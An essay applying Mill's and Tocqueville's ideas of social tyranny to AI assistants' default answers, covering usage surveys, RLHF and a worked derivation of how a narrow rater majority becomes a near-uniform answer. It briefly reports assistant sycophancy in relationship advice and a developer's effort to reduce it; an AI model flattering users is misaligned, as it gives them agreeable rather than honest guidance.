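# The social tyranny of prevailing opinion and AI assistants that people reason with

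## Social tyranny, legal coercion and AI defaults

Social tyranny is John Stuart Mill's term for a society imposing its opinions and habits of life on dissenters by means other than legal penalties. He used it in *On Liberty* (1859), an essay about how much power society may rightly exercise over the individual. Alexis de Tocqueville had earlier written in *Democracy in America* that majority opinion in the United States had power over thought without needing the support of law.

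AI assistants have given the idea of social tyranny a new application. An assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that people use to ask questions, write, make decisions and think things through. One assistant can answer hundreds of millions of people, and it answers them in broadly the same way unless they ask for something different. Some of these default answers may bring a majority's opinion into private reasoning, which laws rarely reach. Whether that amounts to social tyranny depends on what Mill meant by the term and on how an assistant comes to have default answers.

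### Mill's two tyrannies

Mill's first chapter opens with the history of liberty, which for centuries meant protection against rulers who stood apart from the people and often against them. Subjects won rights from their kings and, later, constitutional checks. Once voters could choose and dismiss their governors, some reformers decided such limits were no longer needed, since a nation would hardly tyrannise over itself. Mill thought the example of a large working democratic republic showed that they were wrong. In practice, self-government meant that each person was governed by everyone else, and the will of the people was the will of their largest or most active part, the majority or "those who succeed in making themselves accepted as the majority".

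Prevailing opinion, in Mill's sense, means the views and feelings dominant in a society at a given time, whether a majority holds them or only the most influential people do. Mill adds that wherever one class is dominant, much of the country's morality comes from that class's interests.

Prevailing opinion can control conduct through officials, who enforce rules with state penalties. Mill calls this the tyranny of the magistrate, and the modern term is legal coercion. People can also punish nonconformity themselves, through disapproval, exclusion and the steady expectation that everyone will live as others do. Mill considers this social tyranny "more formidable than many kinds of political oppression" and gives two reasons.

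Mill's first point is that social tyranny leaves "fewer means of escape". He does not explain why, but the contrast with law suggests a reason. A court can hear a challenge to a law, a legislature can repeal it, and people can sometimes break it in private or move somewhere it does not apply. Social disapproval has no written text that people can challenge, and no institution can withdraw it.

Mill's second reason is that opinion reaches further than law. Law deals with a limited list of acts, while opinion extends to dress, friendship, worship, taste and the way people raise their children. Mill thought opinion could even prevent an independent character from forming, not just stop one from acting. He conceded that the penalties of opinion are usually milder than those of law, but his argument rests almost entirely on how much of life opinion covers and how hard it is to escape.

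Custom strengthens the hold of prevailing opinion. Mill observes that people of any age and country find their own rules self-evident and seldom think that such rules need reasons. Custom is proverbially second nature, and Mill complains that people keep mistaking it for the first. An AI assistant that gives the customary answer without marking it as customary could deepen that mistake.

Mill still leaves many rules to public opinion, because some rules have to exist and law would handle these badly. The essay's central principle, that society may interfere with a person's liberty of action only to prevent harm to others, applies equally to legal penalties and to "the moral coercion of public opinion". A person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but never to compel or punish them.

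This makes it harder to call an AI assistant an instrument of social tyranny. An assistant that offers a view and gives its grounds seems to be persuading, which Mill allows and which his defence of free discussion later in the essay requires. To support the charge, a critic would have to show that the assistant either penalises dissent, as a disapproving neighbour does, or settles the matter before the user has weighed it, as custom does.

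### How an assistant comes by its defaults

Developers build an assistant in stages, first training a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. The network learns grammar, facts and much about what people usually write on a given subject. When prompted about marriage, it most readily produces the things people commonly say about marriage.

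The raw network makes a poor assistant, so developers next collect human ratings. Raters see two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers raters will like, then adjust the assistant until its answers score well with that model. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

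Developers also write rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a long document of them, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has one that it calls a constitution. Such rules can be used directly in training. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user. An automatic classifier had flagged sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships. Anthropic generated artificial relationship scenarios, had the model write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude, rather than a human rater, grade how well the responses fitted the constitution. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in relationship advice. Anthropic can't attribute the drop to this training in particular, because too much else changes between models, but the episode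 is a fair example of how a developer deliberately tries to change an assistant's behaviour.

Finally, after training, the company or a business that builds its own product on the model places system instructions before the conversation, usually where the user does not see them. A bank might instruct its assistant to discuss only banking.

A default is what an assistant says or does when the user has given no instruction on the point. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for written policies that users or developers can override, as distinct from fixed rules. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user who wants help making a bomb should meet a hard boundary, but a user who asks to be roasted should generally get a roast, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. The definition used here also covers behaviour that nobody wrote down, such as which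 consideration an answer puts first, or which way of life it treats as needing an explanation.

Suppose a woman of 25 with a good job asks an assistant whether she should give it up and enter a convent. She probably won't say which religious outlook the answer should assume, so the assistant has to start from a default. She can change that default with one sentence ("answer as a Catholic spiritual director would"), but only if she has noticed it. For users who do notice, this seems an easier escape than any that Mill's dissenter had.

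### What "majority-set" can mean

A majority-set default takes its content from a majority. This can happen in three different ways, which people who argue about "democratic" AI often conflate. The convent example helps distinguish them. Suppose most people in a country think that a young woman with good prospects should not throw them away on religious life.

An elected government could have this opinion built into assistants. A legislature might require them to encourage young people to stay in paid work. A ministry might achieve a similar result by buying only assistants that do this, if the supplier then found it cheaper to sell everyone the same version. Either way, there is a published rule, and voters can remove the people who made it. Mill still saw a danger in this arrangement. In the England of 1859, public opinion constrained people heavily and the law constrained them lightly,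 which Mill attributed partly to an old habit of regarding the government as the public's opponent. He expected that once the majority came to see the government's power as its own, the state would threaten individual liberty as much as public opinion already did.

Another route is public consultation, in which a company or public body recruits a sample of citizens, invites them to propose and vote on rules for the assistant, and trains it on the rules that win. The participants know what they are voting on. But few people take part, the result depends on whom the organisers invited and how they worded the choices, and dissenters cannot reverse it at a later election.

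When ratings are pooled, raters compare two answers at a time and pick the one that seems better. If most of them prefer the reply that urges caution about the convent, training will tend to push the assistant toward caution, and the raters who disagreed can leave little trace. Nobody has voted on the question of religious vocations, or even been asked it, so there is no result to publish or contest. The majority is also only a majority of raters, who may or may not resemble the country.

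A default that a company chooses alone is none of these. When OpenAI's staff decide what counts as a sensible default, the content comes from the company, even if the staff consult experts or guess at what customers will accept. The natural complaint is that a private firm has too much power, which is an older and more familiar complaint than Mill's. The distinction is not sharp, though, because a firm that persuaded people its own preferences were plain common sense would fit Mill's description of those who pass for the majority.

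In most assistants, training text, ratings, company rules and legal requirements can all affect a single answer, so the label "majority-set" applies to a particular default and seldom to a whole assistant.

### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when the question was worded a little differently. Daily users make up 24% of adults. Searching for information is the most common purpose, at 42% of all adults. Smaller shares use chatbots for medical advice (20%), news (13%) and emotional support or advice (10%).

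Health figures are higher when the question is broader. A survey by the health research organisation KFF found that 29% of Americans use AI tools at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) lists making one's own diagnosis among the reasons people give. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that, in a survey of 2,000 UK adults, 31% of regular users turned to language models for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. Of everyone surveyed, 38% said they trusted such systems for advice on personal relationships.

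A few companies supply most of these answers. Pew Research Center found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 6% use Claude. Some people also read AI answers without using a chatbot. While 49% of adults use chatbots, 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% read the summaries but don't use chatbots.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) counts more than 1 billion ChatGPT users worldwide. Citing Bloomberg, the Chinese outlet DoNews reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) that the company's figure had passed 1.2 billion a week by December 2026. OpenAI sorts messages into asking (seeking information or clarification), doing (getting the system to produce something) and expressing (sharing views or feelings without making a request). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* put asking at 49% of messages, and asking is still the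 largest category of non-work messages in the company's 2026 data.

"Asking" is a loose measure here because it includes factual questions, such as the boiling point of ethanol, as well as questions about the ethics of divorce. Anthropic's study of guidance used a narrower measure. From a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic kept about 639,000 from distinct users and looked for those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Roughly 38,000, or 6%, qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. But the study excluded requests for opinions in general terms, so it doesn't measure how often people ask Claude what to think about euthanasia or immigration. The surveys above don't measure that either. People plainly consult assistants about their own lives in very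 large numbers, but it is much less clear how many consult them about contested public questions.

The figures on AI use also come from the developers themselves. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* reports AI researchers' complaint that companies release only the data they want others to see. Anthropic has since let three outside groups design their own studies, though Claude sorted the conversations and the researchers saw only the resulting categories. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), a Stanford University laboratory reports that over half of the Claude conversations it studied involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction themselves and Claude assisted. This suggests that users don't simply accept what Claude tells them,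 although a person can direct a task closely and still accept the assistant's starting assumptions.

### The question

Does a majority-set default strengthen social tyranny more than a law that binds only conduct?

Comparing legal coercion with AI defaults works only if the majority and its opinion are the same in both cases. In the convent example, a law could forbid women to take religious vows and fine those who did. The 25-year-old would still be free to believe in her vocation, say so, campaign for repeal and perhaps take her vows abroad. Alternatively, there could be no such law, and the defaults of the assistants that she, her parents and her friends consult could reflect the same majority's opinion. She could then enter any convent she liked, but whenever she, her parents or her friends asked an assistant about it, the answer would start from the assumption that she was probably making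 a mistake.

The law takes more from her, because it keeps her out of the convent. But the comparison is about which of the two adds more to the power of prevailing opinion over dissenters, and the law does add to it. A ban can teach the public that nuns are disreputable, and the disapproval may outlast the fines. The phrase "binds only conduct" also excludes laws against speech. A law that dictates what assistants tell people is a way of making a majority-set default, so it belongs with the defaults in this comparison.

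How much the default adds to social pressure depends largely on what the assistant replaces. Anthropic points out that no one can tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would otherwise have asked. If the woman would have gone to an aunt who shares the majority's view, the default may add little to the pressure she was already under. It adds a good deal more if she would have gone to a nun or thought the matter through alone. Mill's two reasons supply the rest of the test, which is whether people can escape the default at least as easily as a law, and whether it reaches into parts of life that the law leaves alone.

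## How majority opinion governs thought in Tocqueville, and whether an assistant can do the same

Mill writes more about how much of life public opinion controls than about how it shapes a particular person's thinking. Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* is more helpful on the second question. Tocqueville, a French magistrate, toured the United States in 1831 and 1832 and published the book in two volumes, in 1835 and 1840. It describes three ways in which a democratic public can come to govern thought. People who share an opinion can shun anyone who publicly departs from it. They can also supply opinions that others adopt without examining them. Finally, a mild, protective government can make so many decisions for people that they lose the habit of thinking.

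One case is enough to test all of these on an AI assistant. A vet works in a town that depends on dairy farming, where nearly everyone believes there is nothing wrong with keeping cows for milk. He has begun to doubt this, mainly because farmers usually take calves from their mothers soon after birth. Most of his clients are farmers, and he has told nobody about his doubts. He asks an assistant whether dairy farming is wrong. Suppose the assistant's default on this question follows majority opinion, which is much the same in his country as in his town. The answer treats dairy farming as normal, explains how to do it humanely, and mentions near the end that some people object to it altogether.

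### Shunning

Tocqueville says that Americans discuss a question freely while the majority is undecided. Once it has decided, supporters and opponents alike fall silent and agree that the decision was right. From then on, a writer can say whatever he likes within the barriers the majority sets around opinion, but he is shunned if he goes beyond them. (Henry Reeve's Victorian translation has "barriers"; others have "circle".)

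Tocqueville says that a writer who goes beyond the limits set by majority opinion loses his political career, though not his life, because he has offended the only people who could advance him. He doesn't gain fame either. Before publishing, he believed that many others agreed with him. Now his opponents denounce him loudly, while those who do agree keep quiet and abandon him for fear that people will shun them too. In the end he gives in and stops writing, as if he were sorry for having told the truth.

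Tocqueville thought that majority opinion suppressed dissent better than censorship did. He points out that the Inquisition never stopped anti-religious books from circulating in Spain, whereas the American majority "removes the wish of publishing them". He came across unbelievers in America but no publication that represented them. Kings controlled opinion less well partly because a dissenter could usually find protection, from the common people under an absolute monarch or from the throne or the aristocracy in a freer country. Americans elected their legislators, served on juries and in some states chose their judges, so a person wronged by the public could appeal only to the same public.

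An assistant can do almost none of this to the vet. It isn't his client or neighbour, and it has no vote or friendship to withhold. If he tells it that dairy farming is cruel, nobody in town hears of it. The assistant might decline to help him or sound disapproving, but even a stern answer doesn't affect his livelihood or friendships. Whether such a response would count as a penalty in Mill's sense needs separate treatment.

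A user's conversation with an assistant is not perfectly private. Anthropic's research on personal guidance drew on users' exchanges with Claude. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, an essay in the political magazine Compact, predicts that AI will make anonymous speech impossible by identifying the same speaker across platforms. A user who thinks someone may read the conversation has a reason to censor himself. But he probably fears a company, an employer or the police, and only indirectly the disapproval of his neighbours.

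The threat of shunning can also reach the vet through the assistant. If he asks for help with a letter to the local paper about the calves, a careful assistant might point out that he could lose clients. This would be sound advice, and a friend would probably tell him the same. But if every would-be dissenter in the country gets a similar warning while deciding whether to publish, fewer letters will appear. Tocqueville's point about Spain was that control is most effective when it suppresses the wish to publish. The assistant would discourage dissenters by accurately describing the penalties their neighbours would impose, without adding any of its own.

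### Ready-made belief

Tocqueville opens the second volume by observing that Americans had not read Descartes, yet nobody followed his maxims better. Each of them relied on his own reason and disliked taking anything on another man's word. They still seemed to him to think remarkably alike, which is somewhat puzzling, since one would expect such people to disagree about nearly everything.

Tocqueville's explanation starts from the fact that everybody takes most beliefs on trust. Life is too short to prove them all, and even a great philosopher believes "a million of things on the faith of other people". Members of a society also need some shared beliefs to act together. Tocqueville calls this dependence a "salutary servitude", because a person who borrows most of his opinions has time to examine the few he cares about. Intellectual authority will therefore always exist somewhere, but people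 place it in different sources.

In an aristocracy, people place intellectual authority in a superior person or class. Equality makes that difficult, since people who closely resemble their neighbours see no reason to think any one of them wiser. But the same resemblance leads them to trust the majority, because if everyone has roughly equal powers of judgment, the truth is probably on the side of the greater number. That inference is reasonable when people have judged separately, but much weaker when most of them got the opinion from one another. A man who feels equal to any other citizen also feels very small beside all of them together, so he adopts the public's opinions on philosophy, morals and politics without examining them. Tocqueville thought that even religion in America owed its strength less to revelation than to common opinion.

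A person in this position may not feel that he is giving way. Halikias (2025), in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*, quotes a later passage about a man who finds the majority against him. He starts to doubt his strength, then his right, and is soon close to admitting that he is wrong. The majority "does not need to constrain him; it convinces him". Halikias argues that people devoted to equality watch for anyone setting up as their superior, so they are badly prepared for impersonal authority, such as that of public opinion, the market or a bureaucracy.

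This part of Tocqueville fits an assistant best. The vet would resent the biggest farmer in the district telling him what to think about calves. An assistant has no such standing in the town, and it will produce a finished opinion in seconds on almost any subject. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to regard large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print and internet search, which also let people use information that others have accumulated. On that description, an assistant does nearly what Tocqueville's majority did for its members, and does it on request. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns of a further risk, that because the models rely on prediction, their fluent, consistent answers may displace people's more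 idiosyncratic ways of reasoning.

An essay in Compact by a teacher of political philosophy goes further, arguing that an assistant's answers reflect what people would say on average in that context, so trusting them means mistaking conventional wisdom for truth. This is too simple, because ratings and written rules can move an assistant some distance from the average opinion in its training text.

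Some writers place what assistants say closer to expert opinion. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models a "technocratising force". In his view, social media shifted influence from experts to the masses, and the models shift it back. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch provides some evidence for this in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He tested the most widely used chatbots against tens of thousands of people's answers to questions about policy and society. The chatbots differed in subtle ways, but he found that the results strongly supported the view that they are depolarising and technocratising.

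If Williams is right, people who consult assistants are in one respect more like the people in Tocqueville's aristocratic societies, who took their opinions from a learned class, than like those in his democracies. That would be a serious objection to calling the assistant the voice of the majority, and it is strongest on questions that experts can settle. On the vet's question, research might establish how much distress separation causes a calf, but it can't by itself settle whether milk is worth the distress. An assistant could well take its answer about the calf's distress from animal scientists and its answer about whether milk is worth it from the general public. If it gave both in the same even tone, the vet might not notice that the source had changed. A consensus among influential experts can also itself be prevailing opinion in Mill's sense.

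Tocqueville's remarks on salutary servitude also limit the complaint, because he approved of borrowed belief when it frees a person to think about something else. The vet borrows harmlessly when he asks an assistant to explain pension rules or the history of the Corn Laws. But dairy farming is one of the few questions he has set aside to examine for himself, so a ready-made answer does the most damage there if he treats it as final. He may not, since he arrived with a doubt. The assistant also gives him reasons, and he can ask it for the reasons on the other side, which is more than anyone in the town has offered him. According to Tocqueville, a democratic public imposes its opinions by weight of numbers rather than by persuasion. An assistant that gives reasons differs from that public in this respect, although experiments are needed to find out how far people weigh a machine's arguments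 and how far they simply yield to it.

Tocqueville's description of belief without inquiry fits the vet's neighbours more closely. They have never doubted dairy farming and don't ask the assistant about it. They ask for a week of family menus, a school project on the local economy or a speech for the agricultural show, and each answer includes the assumption that milk is unobjectionable.

Tocqueville also expected public opinion to be extremely powerful among equals even if they lived under a king. He thought majority rule strengthens the public's intellectual power, because people readily credit whoever has power over them with superior wisdom, but he denied that this intellectual power rests on law. If he was right, a town could repeal every law that favours dairy farmers and the vet would find it hardly any easier to speak. His reasoning also suggests that a default set by an elected government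 would influence users somewhat more than the same default set by a company, if they knew who had set it.

### Tutelage

Near the end of the second volume, Tocqueville tries to describe a kind of oppression he cannot name, since both "despotism" and "tyranny" seem wrong to him. He imagines a multitude of people, equal and alike, each absorbed in small pleasures, family and a few friends. They live under a government that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It keeps them safe, manages their main concerns and regulates their inheritances. It would resemble a parent if it were preparing them for adulthood, but it aims to keep them children, and it ends up sparing them the trouble of thinking.

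A network of small, uniform rules covers society. These rules seldom force people to act but constantly hinder them from acting. People stop using their will in small matters and gradually lose the ability to use it in large ones. Tocqueville considered the small matters more dangerous because everyone has to obey in them every day, while the great occasions for obedience are rare and affect few people. He doubted that a nation that had given up running its own affairs could still choose good rulers.

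A tutelary government of this sort makes rules about conduct and none about belief, yet over time those rules leave people unable to think for themselves. This complicates any sharp contrast between laws that bind what people do and influences on what they think.

Whether the vet comes under tutelage depends on what he asks for. If he asks for the arguments about dairy farming and then spends a month thinking them over, he does not. But he might ask the assistant what he ought to conclude, whether to tell his wife, how to put it to her, and whether to give up cattle and treat cats and dogs instead, and each time do as it suggests. That is close to what Tocqueville feared, except that no rule obliges the vet to ask and he can stop at any time. This freedom matters, but less than it seems to. Tocqueville's contemporaries wanted both to be led and to remain free, and they consoled themselves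 that they had elected their guardians. A person who has chosen his own assistant has a similar consolation.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an extreme case, in which an AI system vastly more intelligent than today's relieves people of the fatigue of making decisions, and they gladly let it choose their dinner, partners, jobs and votes. The paper concludes, much as Tocqueville did, that citizens without autonomy can't vote freely. The evidence on present use is milder, since the Stanford laboratory found that people mostly direct Claude themselves.

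Cosmos Institute's *Tocqueville and Technology* prints the two winning entries from an essay contest about whether AI fulfils or transforms Tocqueville's fear. Chris Pang, an AI researcher, thinks that tutelage used to face a practical limit, because personal tutors, who can shape a pupil precisely, are scarce and slow, and the standard lessons that reach everyone aren't tailored to anyone. AI tutors could tailor lessons to each pupil and still reach everyone. Even the rulers in *Brave New World* couldn't do this, since they conditioned people by caste and a misfit could slip through. The other winner, who is anonymous, argues that Tocqueville's state had a reason to stop short of complete tutelage, because it still needed people who could work, vote, administer and fight. If AI takes over those functions, governments may no longer need capable citizens, who would then become superfluous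 rather than be treated as children.

Tocqueville was describing a government, and both essays move some way from that. *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, from the US advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, stays closer by applying the passage to OpenAI's proposals for the state to manage and fund the economic transition to AI. Who does the guarding matters for AI defaults because Tocqueville ranked the possible guardians. He thought an elected power much better than an unaccountable person or body, since people who obey an elected power can imagine that they are obeying themselves, but he was satisfied with neither. By that ranking, a default that a company chooses alone is worse as tutelage than one set by the majority, even though the majority-set default does more to carry the majority's opinion into people's thinking.

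### Whether AI merges two dangers

Cosmos Institute, which funds fellowships and AI prototypes, applies Tocqueville to AI in its recent lecture *Greatness and the Machine*. The lecture distinguishes two of Tocqueville's fears, the tyranny of the majority and the tutelary power, and maintains that they stayed separate in his time. Public opinion influenced what people thought and the state governed what they did, which left people room to stand between them. According to the lecture, AI combines the two in a single helpful interface that works on each person privately.

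The lecture illustrates this with an imaginary journalist, Elena, who first has an assistant summarise long documents and sharpen her interview questions. It learns her subject and her style, and she begins to use it by default. Her editor is pleased with how fast she works. She feels more independent than ever, but she is following a line of inquiry that she didn't find herself. Her rivals consult the same assistant and receive the same consensus, so nobody writes the story that would have challenged it.

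This exaggerates the separation in Tocqueville. Halikias finds majority tyranny in the first volume closely connected to tutelary despotism in the second, and notes that the passages on each run parallel. The chapter on tutelary despotism supports him. The power it describes relieves people of thinking as well as of managing their affairs, and each person submits to it because he believes that the people at large, rather than any particular class, control it. Trusting the public's judgment therefore makes it easier to accept the public as a guardian.

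A more modest version of the claim about AI survives this correction. An assistant can do a chore and supply an opinion in the same reply. If the vet asks for a leaflet advising farmers on housing newborn calves, the assistant saves him an hour, but it also gives him several paragraphs that take for granted separating calves from their mothers early. He wanted help with the writing, not advice on ethics. A government office could do work for him and a neighbour could tell him the town's opinion, but he would usually have known which of them he was dealing with. It is unclear how often this changes anyone's mind. Elena is a made-up example, and the lecture offers no evidence that journalists' stories have in fact converged in this way.

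Cosmos Institute takes up an obvious objection, that teachers, parents and traditions also get to people first and form their judgment. It answers that a good teacher sets questions to prepare pupils to set their own, while a tutelary power is content for people to need it forever. This distinction is hard to apply to an assistant because it depends on purpose, and a developer may want its users both to become more capable and to keep coming back. Results are easier to check. One could ask whether, after a year of talking to the assistant, the vet argues about dairy farming better or worse when he has no access to it.

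### The assistant as a private refuge

There is a good case that the assistant would help the vet more often than the town.

Tocqueville sometimes met Americans who deplored the defects of their laws and the ignorance of the public, and who told him so because he was "a stranger and a bird of passage". An assistant is a similar stranger, but it is available every evening and has a good command of the arguments. The vet can put his doubt into words for the first time, learn that philosophers have defended it at length, and hear the best objections without the risk that a farmer will move his cattle to another practice. He can also ask how many people agree with him. This matters because people who believe they are alone tend to keep quiet, which leads others to believe that they are alone too. Political scientists call this a spiral of silence.

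In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) makes a related argument about power. In his optimistic scenario, AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, so ordinary citizens can check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. If he is right, a lone dissenter like the vet should gain more than most, because the vet needs good arguments and the town's majority can get by without them.

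But the confidences Tocqueville heard did not reassure him. He remarks that these truths were useless to him, and that the people who told him went on speaking differently in public. They had evidently been candid in private for years without ending the public silence. If the vet talks freely to an assistant but says nothing in public, the town looks as unanimous as ever, and he may feel less need to find the one farmer who shares his unease. Compact predicts that AI will leave people more alike and also more alone, and confiding in an assistant could add to their isolation even while it helps them keep their own views.

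Tocqueville's remedies for isolation all bring people into public life. Nobody can quietly oppress citizens who have formed an association. A free press lets the weakest person appeal to the whole nation, and courts must hear anyone who comes to them, however humble. The anonymous essayist in Cosmos Institute's contest likewise puts his hopes in clubs, parishes and crafts, which need their members in a way that states and markets may not, since a chess club can't exist without players. An assistant can't replace any of these, but it could easily lead the vet to them by finding him a society of vets with similar doubts or helping him with that letter to the paper. He would have to ask for this help, or the developers would have to make the assistant suggest it by default.

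How much refuge the vet gets from an assistant also depends on which majority its default follows. The town and the country agree about milk, so when he turns from his neighbours to an assistant, he meets the same opinion, expressed more politely. If he instead doubted a purely local belief, such as that nobody decent sells land to an outsider, a default that followed national opinion would support him against the town. It would also support a teenager with doubts in a strict religious community, or a novice who wants to leave her convent.

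However, the religious community and the convent are small minorities in the country. A default that helps the doubting novice leave also exposes a young woman who is thinking of entering to the national majority's view that she is probably making a mistake. Such defaults can weaken the hold of many local majorities, which is a real gain for the people inside them, while strengthening the hold of one much larger majority over them all.

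## How divided opinion becomes one default answer

Nearly everyone in the vet's town agrees about milk, so a default that follows their opinion will be one-sided. On many other questions the public is more evenly divided, but the usual training methods can still turn a modest majority's opinion into the answer an assistant gives nearly every time. This can happen without anyone intending to silence the minority.

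Suppose a man's widowed mother can no longer live alone, and he asks an assistant whether she should move in with his family or go into a care home. In his country, 60% of people would recommend the care home and 40% would recommend taking her in. Nothing in his message favours either option.

### What the training text contributes

Before developers collect any ratings, the network can only continue text, and it will continue the man's question differently on different tries. If it reproduced its training text faithfully, it would give each recommendation about as often as people had written it, which isn't the same as how many people agree with it. Care-home companies and newspaper columnists write a great deal about ageing parents, while a family that takes a grandmother in may never write about it.

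Word frequency is also a poor predictor of which answer models favour. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. He compared their favourite answers with general lists of word frequency. Of the answers the models gave, the favourite was the most common word in general use in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the models named carrot as a vegetable 92% of the time and potato hardly ever. On average, the favourite took 63% of answers, compared with the 12% it would have taken if the models had drawn answers in proportion to word frequency.

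Word frequency is a crude measure because it counts every potato in every recipe, not just the times people offer a potato as an example of a vegetable. Parikh also examined a few openly published networks when they could still only continue text. Given about six popular answers in each category, they already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Networks seem to learn from text which answer is typical, not just which word is common. They may learn which advice about ageing parents is typical in the same way.

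### What ratings keep and what they lose

Next, raters compare the model's draft answers. Suppose answer A recommends the care home, answer B recommends taking the mother in, and 60% of raters choose A, matching opinion in the country. Disagreement on this scale is ordinary. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two well-known projects with disagreement rates of 23% and 37%, even with trained raters.

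Developers commonly turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, which engineers call rewards, and $e$ is the constant 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Training sets the rewards so as to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With 60% choosing A, the gap between the rewards has to satisfy

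$$e^{r_A-r_B}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}=1.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_A-r_B=\ln 1.5\approx 0.405$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

Anyone could still work back from the gap of 0.405 to the exact split of 60 to 40, but not to who was on each side. The gap could come from two firm camps, such as raters who grew up with a grandparent in the house and raters who didn't, or from a crowd who were all nearly indifferent. A rater who feels strongly counts for no more than one who hardly cares. If the man doesn't mention that he belongs to a community where almost everyone takes parents in, the rewards are the same for him as for anyone else.

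Raters can also choose only between the drafts they are shown. If both drafts recommended a care home and differed only in tone, the 40% could not show what they thought. That is a loss if people want different things from an assistant, and they evidently do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found substantial variation in preferences among 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries.

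### How 60 to 40 becomes 98 to 2

Developers then adjust the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, the reference model. Without the penalty, training can push a model towards strange text that happens to score well. The aim is to find the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

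Here $y$ is any possible answer to the man's question, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives it, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference model gives it, and $r(y)$ is its reward. The sign $\sum_y$ means adding up over all possible answers, so the left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. Developers choose $\beta$ (beta), a positive number that sets how heavily this movement is penalized.

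This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives the odds that the man hears about the care home:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the fraction on the right is 1 and the odds are 1.5 raised to the power $1/\beta$.

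| β | Odds in favour of the care home | Share of answers recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | about 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | about 3,300 to 1 | 99.97% |

The raters and their opinions are the same in every row. At β = 1 the model's answers match those opinions, and at β = 0.1 the view held by 40% of raters almost disappears from the answers. A narrower majority dominates this much only at a lower β. Raters who split 51 to 49 produce answers that split about 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, 51% is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time.

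GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the same formula and conclude that the loss of variety follows from the formula itself. Small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability, so even a perfectly trained model will concentrate on one kind of answer when β is low. At β = 0.001, they find effectively a single answer left.

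Developers have good reason to sharpen the majority's choice when the minority has made a mistake. If 60% of raters notice that one answer has the arithmetic right and the other 40% miss it, developers don't want an assistant that gets the sum wrong 40% of the time. Sharpening is much harder to defend when the minority has different values, but the formula treats both cases alike because its only input is a gap of 0.405.

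### When writers and raters disagree

The trained model's answer also depends on the reference model, which can reflect a different majority. Suppose people who write about ageing parents mostly favour taking them in, so the reference model recommends this nine times in ten, while raters still prefer the care home by 60 to 40. At β = 1 the trained model recommends taking the mother in 86% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it recommends the care home 86% of the time. β therefore determines whether the writers' or the raters' majority view prevails, and neither of these values reproduces the 60 to 40 split in the man's country.

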